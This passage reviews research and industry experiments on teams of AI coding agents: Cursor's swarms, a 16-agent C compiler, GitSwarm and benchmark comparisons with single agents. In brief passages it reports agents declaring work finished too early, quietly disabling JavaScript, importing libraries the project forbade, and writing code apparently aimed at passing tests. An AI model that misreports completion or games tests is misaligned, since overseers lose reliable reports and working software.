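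Agents held the file's lock too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, and others changed the file without holding the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.

Cursor then let agents read the file at any time and rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This approach, called optimistic concurrency control, was more robust. But the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the difficult parts of the project.

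### Splitting planning from coding

Cursor next gave agents different jobs. Lin's February 2026 account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes two designs that Cursor tried and dropped. In one, a planner wrote the plan, an executor handed out tasks, workers did them, and a judge decided whether to run another cycle. Each cycle took as long as its slowest worker. In the other, a single lead agent planned, launched workers, reviewed their code and merged it. With so many duties, the lead sometimes stopped launching workers, wrote code itself or declared the job finished too early.

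Cursor settled on a tree structure. A root planner is responsible for the whole request. It studies the project and creates tasks but writes no code. When part of the job is large enough to divide again, the planner launches a subplanner responsible for only that part, and the subplanner can launch subplanners of its own.

A worker carries out one task in its own copy of the repository, with no information about the larger system and no communication with other workers. When it finishes, it writes one handoff to the planner that created the task, covering what it did, what it found, and any concerns or departures from the instructions. The planner can then create new tasks in response.

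A root planner with five subplanners, each managing 20 workers, forms a tree of 106 agents with 105 links, compared with 5,565 links if every agent could message every other. If each agent sends one 500-token handoff to the agent above it, each subplanner reads 10,000 tokens and the root reads 2,500. A single lead with 100 workers would read 50,000. The tree doesn't reduce the amount of code each worker has to load.

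In *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026), Lin explains the tree mainly as a way to save context. A single agent on a large job has to keep track of both the overall goal and the current detail, and Lin thinks this is why long-running agents drift. In a tree, the planner's context doesn't fill up with code details, and each worker can use its whole context for one narrow piece. Lin suspects that saving context matters more than running agents in parallel, but Cursor's experiments don't separate the two effects.

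### What the browser project produced

Cursor tested the approach by having agents build a web browser in Rust, and in about a week they wrote over a million lines of code. In Willison's (2026) interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin said that about 2,000 agents worked at once at the peak, around 300 on each machine, with the machines assigned to different parts of the browser. One group that Willison watched had been running for 46 hours and had 111 workers active under nine planners. It had sent 12.9 billion tokens to the model and received 514 million, a ratio of about 25 to 1. Lin also said that most commits (saved sets of changes) caused no merge conflict, because the planners divided the work into parts that rarely overlapped.

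Cursor found it faster to accept a small, steady rate of errors than to require every commit to be fully correct. Under the stricter rule, a single typo could stall the system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and overwrote each other's repairs. Lin recommends a cleanup pass on a copy of the code before release.

The developer embedding-shapes tried to build the version of the browser that Cursor first published and got 34 errors, and could not find a commit among the latest 100 that compiled cleanly (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). On Hacker News, Lin replied that the harness sometimes leaves the repository incomplete but does converge, and shared a newer version that fixed the build. A week after the criticism, Lin showed Willison the browser loading pages from Wikipedia, CNN and GitHub. The pages were usable but slow, and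 an agent had disabled JavaScript. Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works", according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

Workers that didn't talk to each other also worked around unfinished parts on their own. One agent added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, because other agents were still writing the browser's own engine and it needed a working one to continue. The agents imported Taffy, a library that lays out web pages, although the browser was supposed to be written from scratch. Lin blames the instructions, which didn't list the libraries to avoid.

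After criticizing Cursor's project, embedding-shapes directed one Codex agent to build a browser. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that the work took three days and 20,000 lines, and that the browser displayed Willison's site almost correctly. Cursor's agents had written about 1.6 million lines. This is not a controlled comparison, because the two programs have different features and a skilled person steered the single agent throughout, but it does show that line count is a poor measure of how much a large group has achieved.

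### Keeping planners from building the same thing twice

Cursor then rebuilt the swarm, its term for a large group of agents. The new version replaces Git with Cursor's own version control system, because Git makes agents wait for shared locks. The browser swarm peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, and the new system peaks at about 1,000 a second. Every change passes through the version control system, so it can also detect collisions early and enforce some of the rules that follow.

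Sometimes two planners that don't know about each other build the same feature in different ways, which Lin calls "split-brain design". In response, Cursor changed its prompts to require planners to make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and to ensure that no two branches of the tree decide the same question. This would settle a question like the date format in the CSV example, if the planner foresees it.

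Planners that know about each other can also keep reversing each other's changes to the same files. Merging software can't resolve this, because the planners disagree about the design. Cursor has agents record decisions in shared documents, and any code that depends on a decision includes a compiler-checked reference to its document. If two documents contradict each other, a reconciler agent merges them, and the result reaches the affected code through the references. The references should also make an outdated document harder to overlook.

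### Keeping workers out of the same files

When two workers changed the same lines, each usually either overwrote the other's work or abandoned its own. Cursor now gives the conflict to a neutral agent that didn't write either change. This reverses its advice from January, when Lin said workers could resolve conflicts themselves. Cursor had just removed an "integrator" agent because every worker's changes had to wait for it. The neutral agent handles only conflicts, so other work doesn't have to wait.

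*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a manager agent that prepares the project, gives each engineer agent its own copy, and merges the finished changes. The engineer whose commit causes a conflict has to resolve it. The manager also marks certain shared files as restricted, and the engineers have instructions not to commit changes to them.

Conflicts are also more likely in files that every agent needs. Each agent adds a few lines and none is responsible for the file's size, so it grows until it is slow to compare and merge. In Cursor's new swarm, a worker can flag a bloated file. The system then blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it into smaller modules.

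Agents also tend to avoid changing core code even when it needs to change, which Lin attributes to training on projects where people supervise the work. Cursor now lets an agent make a focused change outside its assignment and leave a comment explaining it. Code that relied on the old design then fails to compile, and the agents working on that code find the comment when they investigate the error. Unlike many of the messages in ParallACT, the error alerts only the agents it affects, when they need to know. This method depends on a strict compiler like Rust's, and Lin told Willison that other languages offer less of this checking.

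Cursor also has several reviewers examine the code, each with different information, such as the worker's full transcript, only its output, or only the codebase. No single reviewer caught everything, but together they caught more than any one of them did. Agents also maintain a folder called the Field Guide, whose index goes into every agent's context at the start. Cursor limits the number of lines in the index because otherwise every agent would have to read a growing file, much of it irrelevant to its task.

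### Rebuilding SQLite with the old and new swarms

To compare the two versions, Cursor had each one write SQLite, a widely used database, in Rust. The agents had the 835-page manual but no source code, tests, copy of the program or internet access. Cursor graded the results with sqllogictest, a set of millions of database queries with known answers. It didn't tell the agents that the tests existed, and it checked the runs afterward for cheating.

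Cursor tested both swarms with four combinations of models. In two, a single model, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5, did both the planning and the work. In the other two, Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 planned and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work. After four hours, the new swarm's scores ranged from 73 to 85 percent and the old swarm's from 11 to 77 percent. The new swarm scored higher with every combination, and all four of its runs later reached 100 percent.

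The contrast was greatest with Grok 4.5, where Cursor paused the old swarm before it had run for two hours.

| With Grok 4.5 in both roles | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in about two hours | 68,000 | about 970 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 before the pause | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Rust packages in the project | 54 | 9 |
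| Score after four hours | none, as Cursor had paused it | 80% |

The old swarm's 54 packages included three separate SQL packages, a sign that planners duplicated each other's work. In the same swarm, 1,173 agents changed the most contested file.

Conflicts fell partly because the new swarm made fewer commits. The old swarm had about one conflict per commit. If the new swarm kept up its early pace, it made about 1,900 commits in four hours, so it could have had up to one conflict for every two commits. It still produced a working database, so most of the old swarm's commits probably did nothing useful. The speed of the new version control system can't explain much of the gain, because this run averaged only about one commit every seven seconds.

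With the other models, the old swarm was less chaotic but produced much more code than the new one. When Fable 5 planned, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old one wrote 64,305 lines of database code and the new one wrote 9,908. With Opus 4.8 as planner, the old swarm passed 97 percent of the tests with 19,013 lines, and the new one passed all of them with 4,645. Passing the same tests with less code is good evidence that the new swarm duplicated less work. The tests check only whether queries return the right results, not how fast the database is or how easy it would be to maintain.

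Cursor changed many things at once, so the experiment can't show which helped. Each configuration also seems to have run only once. Lin meant to use GPT-5.6 Sol but dropped it because its runs got out of control and there was no time to adjust the prompts. The results therefore come from models that worked with Cursor's prompts, and another model might need different ones.

### What each combination of models cost

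Some of the costs in this table come from Cursor's chart, as reported in The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

| Planner | Workers | Cost | Graded on the full tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 | Yes |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 "solo" | | $5,153 | Informally |
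| Fable 5 "solo" | | $20,057 | Informally |

In the cheapest run, the Composer workers cost $411, leaving about $928, or 69 percent of the total, for planning. Lin reports that workers used at least 69 percent of the tokens in every run. Planners therefore used at most 31 percent, so their tokens must have cost at least five times as much on average as the workers'. In the GPT-5.5 run, where planner and worker tokens had the same prices, planning accounted for only 11 percent of the bill.

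The GPT-5.5 workers cost $9,373, almost 23 times as much as the Composer workers. The Decoder attributes the difference almost entirely to pricing, but it also reports that the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus run 2.6 billion. A cheaper worker model saves money, but much of this gap comes from the difference in token use. One run of each isn't enough to tell whether Composer needs fewer tokens, Opus writes better plans, or the GPT-5.5 run was unlucky.

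Using a planner with a higher price per token didn't reduce the total cost. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but planning with it cost slightly less because it used far fewer tokens. Its workers then used several times as many tokens as the workers under Opus, and must have cost over $1,300. Shorter plans may have left the workers with more to figure out, but the experiment can't confirm this.

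It is unclear whether the solo runs used a single agent. Lin writes only that the models ran "on their own", and elsewhere in the article describes the GPT-5.5 swarm as GPT-5.5 "alone", so a solo run could be a swarm in which one model fills both roles. If so, the mixed runs cost less because their workers were cheaper, not because of teamwork. Either way, Cursor graded these runs informally and draws no conclusions about their quality. The experiment therefore shows that one swarm beat another, but not that a swarm beats a single agent.

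Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells teams of agents and the Composer model, and Lin calls Grok 4.5 "our" model. According to The Decoder, SpaceX recently acquired Cursor's parent company.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Anthropic's best-known project of this kind used much less structure. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running on Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler without a lead agent or messages to one another. Each agent ran in a loop and usually chose the next most obvious problem.

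An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, to a shared folder in Git. If a second agent tried to claim the same task, Git rejected the claim and the agent had to choose another. After finishing a task, an agent merged the others' changes into its copy, pushed its own and deleted the claim. A new session then began with an empty context. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini found that the agents could resolve them.

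Locks failed for Cursor's 20 agents but worked for Carlini's 16, probably because of what each lock covered. Cursor's agents all waited for one lock on one file, while Carlini's each locked a separate task and could move to another if it was taken. The two projects also used different models, so the lock design may not fully explain the different results.

Even with claims, the bookkeeping can become excessive in a small project. kiankyars (2026) used a similar system with six agents to write a database modeled on SQLite, and 84 of the 154 commits (55 percent) only claimed, released or cleaned up locks. These commits were probably small, so their share of the tokens was likely lower. The shared progress file grew to 490 lines.

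Agents in Carlini's project coordinated largely through the tests. While hundreds were failing, each agent could choose a different one. But building the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was a single task, and all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini then wrote a harness that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new one. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly, and if not, the agent could narrow down which file was at fault. Agents could then find different bugs in different files without discussing who would do what.

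Over two weeks, the agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions, which used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens and cost just under $20,000. Each session averaged about $10 and a million input tokens. The agents had to relearn the project in each session, so Carlini had them keep detailed notes and progress files.

The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three types of processor and passed 99 percent of most compiler test suites. It relied on GCC for one early step of starting Linux on x86 processors, and the programs it compiled ran slower than GCC's even with GCC's optimizations off. Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicate code, because the agents often rewrote functions that already existed. Toward the end, new features frequently broke old ones.

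Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, reviews the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He calls it a competent textbook design but finds that several choices seem aimed at passing the tests and probably won't work well beyond them. Coordinating through tests carries this risk because agents that never discuss the goal have only the tests to guide them. Carlini reports no single-agent run with the same budget, so the project doesn't show what the extra agents contributed.

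### Can a large group do without planners?

Carlini's agents had no planner, and Cursor's first group of equals failed. Shah, Samanta and colleagues (2026) test a group without a planner more systematically in *GitSwarm*. Workers with no assigned roles share a Git repository, and each decides whether to extend someone's work, test it, combine several versions or nominate one as the final answer. Each commit must list the earlier commits it draws on. Workers can also see what others are doing, and about one in six stopped without submitting anything because another worker had already done equivalent work.

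Each worker in GitSwarm can start from any earlier version, so competing versions can stay on separate branches instead of all being merged into one. This avoids many of the collisions that Cursor's rules try to control. At the end, the version with the most nominations wins.

Shah and colleagues tested GitSwarm on 50 tasks from ProgramBench, in which agents must reconstruct a program from its documentation and a copy they can run but not read. GitSwarm scored 79.4 percent with up to 500 workers, running five at a time. A single Codex agent, which the harness repeatedly prompted to continue, scored 65.1 percent with a comparable amount of computation. Both used GPT-5.5.

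This is better evidence that a group helps than Cursor's experiment because a single agent's work was also graded for comparison. But only five workers ran at once, and each started with a fresh context, so part of the gain could come from restarting with access to saved work, which one agent could also do. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the effect of shared memory separately. Reading the repository also took more resources as it grew, and each additional worker brought smaller gains.

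Using a central selector to choose the final version wasn't clearly better or worse than using the workers' nominations. On nine tasks, the selector scored 64.4 percent and the nominations scored 62.1 percent, a difference within the margins of error.

Commercial products now combine these approaches. In Cursor's Projects, announced in September 2026, one coordinator can delegate to thousands of subagents (Lindh, *Introducing Projects*). In November, Cursor added communication between the agents of different teammates, because each teammate may bring requests that no single planner has seen (Khandelwal, *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer*). Google's coding product Antigravity relies more on messages. Its agents split a task and coordinate on a shared message board, and a verifier checks their work (Google, *Swarm (/swarm)*).

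## Do teams of agents write better code than a single agent, and at what cost?

Pruned teams, role-based workflows and Cursor's swarms were mostly compared with other teams. A buyer who already has one capable coding agent needs to know whether a team would do better, and researchers have tested this in two ways.

Suppose one agent solves 50 of 100 tasks at $1 a task, and a team solves 55 at $3 a task. This unmatched comparison shows that five more solutions cost an extra $200. It doesn't show that teamwork helped, because the team also spent three times as much. With $3 a task, the single agent could reason for longer, run more tests or start over after a failure, and it might solve 60. In a matched comparison, both sides get the same amount of computation, so any difference in results comes from how the agents are organized.

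To match budgets, a researcher has to choose what to hold equal, and caching can make the same number of tokens cost different amounts. An agent may also leave part of its budget unused, as the single agent did in Tran and Kiela's equal-budget reasoning tests.

### Near-ties on coding tasks with a matched budget

Kim and colleagues tried to match budgets across 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, using the same prompts and tools for every arrangement. Two of their six benchmarks involve software. These are SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which covers system administration, security and machine-learning tasks done from a command line. The table gives average success across the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Terminal-Bench averages for decentralized and hybrid teams are calculated from individual models' scores.

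| Arrangement | Extra turns | SWE-bench Verified | Change from one agent | Terminal-Bench | Change from one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | | 52.2% | | 34.4% | |
| Independent | 58% | 44.4% | −14.9% | 35.0% | +1.7% |
| Decentralized | 263% | 49.4% | −5.4% | 32.2% | −6.5% |
| Centralized | 285% | 50.6% | −3.1% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Hybrid | 515% | 51.1% | −2.1% | 29.4% | −14.5% |

The changes are relative, so the hybrid team's 2.1 percent decline on SWE-bench Verified is a loss of only 1.1 percentage points. Each model attempted 20 tasks from each benchmark. The averages match the scores of nine models, although the text gives the number as eight, so each arrangement had 180 attempts per benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the single agent solved 94, practically tied with the hybrid team at 92 and the centralized team at 91. The independent team solved 80, probably because nothing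 checks its workers' outputs.

Twenty tasks are too few to reliably compare the arrangements for any one model. Kim and colleagues put the margin of error at about 20 percentage points either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75 percent of the tasks alone and 70 percent in three of the four teams, a difference of one task.

Teams did far better on financial analysis, where the centralized team raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, a relative gain of 80.8 percent. One worker could study regulatory news, another company filings and a third the effect on operations, and the lead then combined their findings. On the Minecraft crafting tasks, every team did worse than the single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was −0.3 percent, but results varied widely between benchmarks.

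Kim and colleagues attribute the coding result to the single agent's high score, which left little room for improvement. A simpler possible explanation is that there is little work to divide, since a SWE-bench task usually involves fixing one fault in an existing program. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Was the budget really matched?

The paper is inconsistent about how it matched token use across systems. One table lists all systems as using an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. If so, a single agent had about 670 tokens for each of its 7.2 turns, and a hybrid team had about 110 for each of its 44.3. But centralized teams had almost the same overall success rate as single agents and only a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens.

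The step limits were also unequal. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while a centralized team could take up to 45, with three workers each taking up to three steps in each of five rounds. Ten steps is very few for this kind of work. Claude Code, for example, made 50 calls on one of the issues that Sepidband and colleagues traced.

Both problems would favor the teams. If the teams had more computation than the single agent, their near-tie on SWE-bench Verified is a worse result than it appears.

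Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. A team's failure rate is only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, independent teams fail on 55.6% of tasks and the single agent on 47.8%, a ratio of 1.16.

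### The 45 percent rule

Kim and colleagues turn their results into a rule of thumb: once a single agent solves more than about 45 percent of a set of tasks, extra agents are unlikely to help. They derive the threshold from a regression, an equation fitted to all 260 results. Two of its terms combine to give the main effect of team size:

(0.040 − 0.236 *P*) × log(1 + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of agents and *P* is the single agent's score, with both terms on a standardized scale. Extra agents help while the bracket is positive. The bracket reaches zero when *P* = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45 percent.

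The threshold could be far from 45 percent, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155.

The 0.236 is also shaky. Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding and cite a p-value of 0.004, adjusted for having only six benchmarks. A p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. But the 0.004 belongs to a different coefficient, which shows that teams also do well on tasks that are easy for one agent. After the same adjustment, the coefficient behind the rule has a p-value of 0.105.

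The equation explains a little over a third of the variation in scores (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the coordination measurements add very little. The equation is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores, and it identified the best one for 87 percent of the combinations held back for testing. When Kim and colleagues tried it on three newer models with a web-browsing benchmark, it predicted that the hybrid team would win every time, but a centralized or decentralized team won each time.

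On the two software benchmarks, the rule made the right call in 15 of 16 cases (94 percent). The individual models' scores reproduce that figure when each single agent is compared with the best of its four teams. But a buyer doesn't know in advance which team will be best, and when the comparison is with the average of the four teams, the rule is right in 13 of 16 cases. On Terminal-Bench, six models scored below 45 percent alone, and the four-team average was higher than the single agent's score for only three of them.

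Chance can also make the rule seem to hold. If an agent and a team both solve half of all such tasks, the agent may still solve only 7 in a sample of 20, which puts it below the threshold. The team will probably solve about 10, so adding it seems to have helped. If the agent happens to solve 13, the team seems to have hurt. Taking the best of four teams adds to the effect, because the luckiest of four equally good teams will usually score above average.

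The later version of the paper, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, is more cautious and calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". Newer results also contradict the rule. In the next test, a team clearly beat a single agent in only one case, where the single agent already scored 77.6 percent.

### Fifty web apps at full price

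Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) covers much more recent models, OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but its comparison is not matched. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, had each model build 50 complete web applications from written specifications. Browser agents then tested each finished app by clicking through it, and the app's score was the share of tests it passed.

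In the team version, a lead could delegate to as many as five subagents at once. It was instructed to split the work into independent parts, delegate each one, and integrate and check the result. Web apps suit this approach better than bug fixes do, because they divide into a database, a server interface, a user interface and deployment. Vals AI ran each model at medium and maximum reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

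| Model and effort | Score, one agent | Score, team | Cost per app, one agent | Cost per app, team | Median minutes, one agent | Median minutes, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT 6 Sol, max | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 | 74.7 | 174.1 |

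Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only Sol's gain of 7.3 points at medium effort was statistically significant (p = 0.005), and it would remain so after correcting for four comparisons. That team had about a third fewer failures than the single agent, a substantial improvement for an extra $1.85 per app.

The other three differences could be due to chance, but they may not be zero. For Opus at maximum effort, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3, so a sizable benefit is possible. At medium effort, it runs from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 2.5, so a large gain is unlikely.

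Most of the extra cost came from cached input, because each subagent rereads the specification and its own work. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per app and the lead read 17 million, while the single agent read 55 million.

Sol's lead divided the app among parallel subagents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's lead usually began by writing a shared contract for how the parts of the app would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in waves, one after another. Opus's teams took up to 2.3 times as long as a single agent.

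### A team or more reasoning?

Vals AI's figures also show what a buyer could get by spending the extra money differently. The table divides the added cost per app by the added points.

| Change | Extra cost per app | Extra points | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one Sol agent at medium effort with one Opus agent at medium effort | $2.86 | 13.9 | $0.21 |
| Give Sol a team at medium effort | $1.85 | 7.3 | $0.25 |
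| Raise a single Sol agent from medium to max effort | $3.60 | 11.4 | $0.32 |
| Give Sol a team at max effort | $3.72 | 1.4 | $2.66 |
| Give Opus a team at max effort | $98.23 | 3.4 | $28.89 |

For Sol at medium effort, spending more on a team raises the score about as much as spending it on more reasoning by a single agent. The team scored 84.9 percent at $3.07, and a straight line between the single agent's two results gives about 83.5 percent at the same cost. This estimate is only a rough substitute for a matched comparison, but it suggests that most of the team's gain came from the extra spending. The team was clearly faster, finishing in 12 minutes, while the single agent at maximum effort took 38.

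Changing the model gave the best value. One Opus agent at medium effort scored higher than Sol's maximum-effort team at less than half the cost, though the two models ran in different harnesses, which may explain part of the difference. Raising the single Opus agent to maximum effort cost almost six times as much and lowered its score by 1.7 points.

### Dividing a small job among specialists

Agents can build parts of a web app in parallel. Two other studies tested teams on smaller jobs, where the reason to add agents is to let each one specialize.

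Code review seems suited to specialists because a reviewer has many separate things to check. Hydra Reviewer assigns each of 18 agents one aspect of code quality, such as security, performance or variable naming. Each agent drafts a comment, checks that it is on topic and removes irrelevant text. Another step filters and combines the 18 results. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared Hydra with one agent whose prompt contains all 18 sets of instructions.

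In a second pair of systems, the agents can call tools, such as a bug predictor and a style checker. The single agent has all the tools, while each agent in the team has one of them and decides when to hand control to another agent. All four systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and reviewed 328 changes to Java programs. Language models graded the review comments.

| System | Clarity, from 1 to 10 | Fully accurate comments | Comments that ask for an improvement | Tokens per review |
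|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra, 18 specialists | 7.97 | 48.6% | 89.3% | 47,222 |
| One agent with all 18 instructions | 8.68 | 55.8% | 94.7% | 1,610 |
| Team with tools | 8.22 | 74.9% | 79.6% | 35,031 |
| One agent with tools | 8.61 | 63.6% | 97.8% | 3,667 |

Hydra used 29 times as many tokens as the single agent and did worse on every measure in the table. Very little of that overhead is conversation between agents. Hydra makes about 55 model calls, three for each of its 18 specialists and one for the final summary, and every specialist needs its own copy of the change and the surrounding code.

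The results for the second pair only partly support the paper's conclusion that single agents match or outperform teams. The team with tools had a higher share of fully accurate comments, by 11 percentage points. When partly accurate comments are included, the single agent leads by 89.3 percent to 85.9 percent. One in five of the team's comments asked for no change to the code, and such comments may be accurate but not very useful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the setup put this team at a disadvantage, because none of its agents could combine the results of several specialized tools on its own.

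Li and colleagues then had the systems rewrite the code in response to comments from human reviewers. The single agent's code had significantly fewer problems than Hydra's on 14 of the 18 aspects. Hydra's average was slightly better on the other four, including correct syntax and correct behavior. Users would probably care more about those two than about the style of the code comments, where the single agent did better. Nobody ran tests on the rewritten code, and the graders' problem counts correlated only moderately with those of human experts (0.40 to 0.68).

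The model's age probably doesn't explain the single agent's success. Following 18 instructions at once is harder than following one, and newer models should be better at following many at once.

Agha and Miqdad's master's thesis, *An Empirical Comparison of Multi-Agent LLM Architectural Patterns* (2026), compared two kinds of team on writing unit tests, short programs that check whether a function gives the right answers. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests for 30 programming puzzles, three times in each arrangement.

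| Arrangement | Successful runs out of 90 | Average cost per task | Median time | Puzzles with the same outcome in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 73 (81.1%) | $0.083 | 35 seconds | 20 of 30 |
| Planner, coder and tester in sequence | 83 (92.2%) | $0.089 | 42 seconds | 25 of 30 |
| Supervisor with an analyst and a writer | 49 (54.4%) | $0.308 | 142 seconds | 14 of 30 |

The sequence of three agents scored 11 points higher than the single agent and cost 7 percent more. This is one of the few results in which a team wrote better code at almost no extra cost. The supervised team cost nearly four times as much as the single agent and did far worse.

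One puzzle illustrates both results. It asks for a function that checks whether two strings can be woven together, each keeping its own order, to make a third, as "abc" and "def" can make "abcdef". In the supervised team, the analyst worked this out correctly, but the writer never received the analyst's reasoning and kept writing tests that expected the opposite answer. The supervisor sent the analyst back to the problem three times and never corrected the writer. The team used 43,957 tokens and failed the puzzle in all three runs. In the sequence, the planner listed inputs and their correct outputs before anyone wrote a test, and the coder received the whole list. That team succeeded on its first attempt with 7,733 tokens.

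Agha and Miqdad found a similar bottleneck in 10 of the 22 supervised runs they examined closely. In 11 of the 90 supervised runs, the supervisor's internal instructions ended up in the test file.

The sequence may have succeeded more because of the plan than because of the number of agents. The single agent wrote all its tests at once and repaired them after they failed. A single agent that first listed the expected outputs could have closed some or all of the gap, but the thesis does not include that version. The 90 runs per arrangement also cover only 30 puzzles, with one model and prompts that Agha and Miqdad did not optimize.

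### Do stronger models gain less from teammates?

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, compared teams of agents with single agents across several popular applications and found that the teams' advantage shrinks as models improve. They reason that teams originally compensated for models' weaknesses with long contexts, memory and tools, which newer models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro handle better.

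The SWE-bench scores from Kim and colleagues fit this trend. GPT-5 nano, the weakest of OpenAI's three models in the study, solved 5 percent of the tasks alone and an average of 31 percent across the four teams. GPT-5 solved 65 percent alone and an average of 60 percent in teams.

However, how much a team helps seems to depend more on the single agent's score on that kind of task than on the model's general ability. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models with identical scores on a general ability index. On web browsing, GPT-5.2 solved 45 percent of the tasks alone, and its best team improved on that by 7 percent. The two Gemini 3 models solved 34 and 36 percent alone, and their best teams improved on that by about 40 percent.

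The same pattern appears in *DrugCoding* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which built a system for drug-discovery programming and tested it with and without its team of agents. The test has 1,250 sessions in which the system must call the right scientific tools with exactly the right inputs, such as long strings that encode molecules. The table orders the models by their score without a team.

| Model | One agent | Team | Difference in points |
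|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.16% | 98.40% | +6.24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 95.76% | 97.36% | +1.60 |
| Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B | 96.88% | 97.76% | +0.88 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 96.96% | 95.36% | −1.60 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 97.60% | 96.32% | −1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 96.64% | −2.16 |
| Kimi K3 | 99.36% | 99.60% | +0.24 |
| Average | 96.79% | 97.35% | +0.56 |

The three models that scored lowest alone did better with a team, and three of the other four did worse. GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most and had the lowest score alone on this task, though it is not a weak model in general.

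The team's average gain of 0.56 points is about seven sessions in 1,250, and it depends on one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Without that model, the team averages 0.4 points below the single agent. The experiment tests exact copying and tool choice more than programming, and Hu and colleagues don't report costs for either version.

Vals AI's results also fit. At medium effort, Sol scored 77.6 percent as a single agent, and a team added 7.3 points. With more reasoning, the single agent scored 89 percent, and a team added an insignificant 1.4 points. So a team may be most useful where a single agent does badly and the buyer can't easily improve it another way.

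Gao and colleagues build on this with a cascade, which can pass a request from one arrangement to the other. Suppose a team costs 2.5 times as much as a single agent, and the user sends every task to the single agent first and gives the team only the failures. If 30 percent of tasks fail, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 1.75 times that of a single agent, compared with 2.5 times for always using the team. The cascade is cheaper as long as fewer than 60 percent of tasks fail, but it needs a reliable way to detect failures, which for code usually means good tests.

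### Why the results disagree

Differences in budget explain part of the disagreement. Vals AI found one significant gain, at 2.5 times the cost, while most of the teams on a supposedly matched budget tied with the single agent on SWE-bench Verified. Budget doesn't explain everything, because the thesis's sequential team beat a single agent at nearly equal cost, and GitSwarm beat a Codex agent that had a comparable amount of computation. In both teams, agents handed over complete work, a written plan in one case and saved code in the other.

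The harness can change whether a team beats a single agent, even on the same tasks. In a follow-up on its two-feature tasks, CooperBench (2026) reports that pairs sharing a Git repository solved 51 percent, a single agent 56 percent, and a team with a lead, a shared task list and a scratchpad 61 percent. In the original CooperBench experiments, where agents could coordinate only by sending messages, pairs solved tasks at about half the single agent's rate. Results can therefore differ more between team setups than between a team and a single agent.

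The results also depend on the choice of tasks. CooperBench and ParallACT use tasks whose parts are likely to conflict, while Vals AI's web apps divide naturally into parts. Hydra's specialists all needed to read the same short piece of code, so dividing the review saved no reading.

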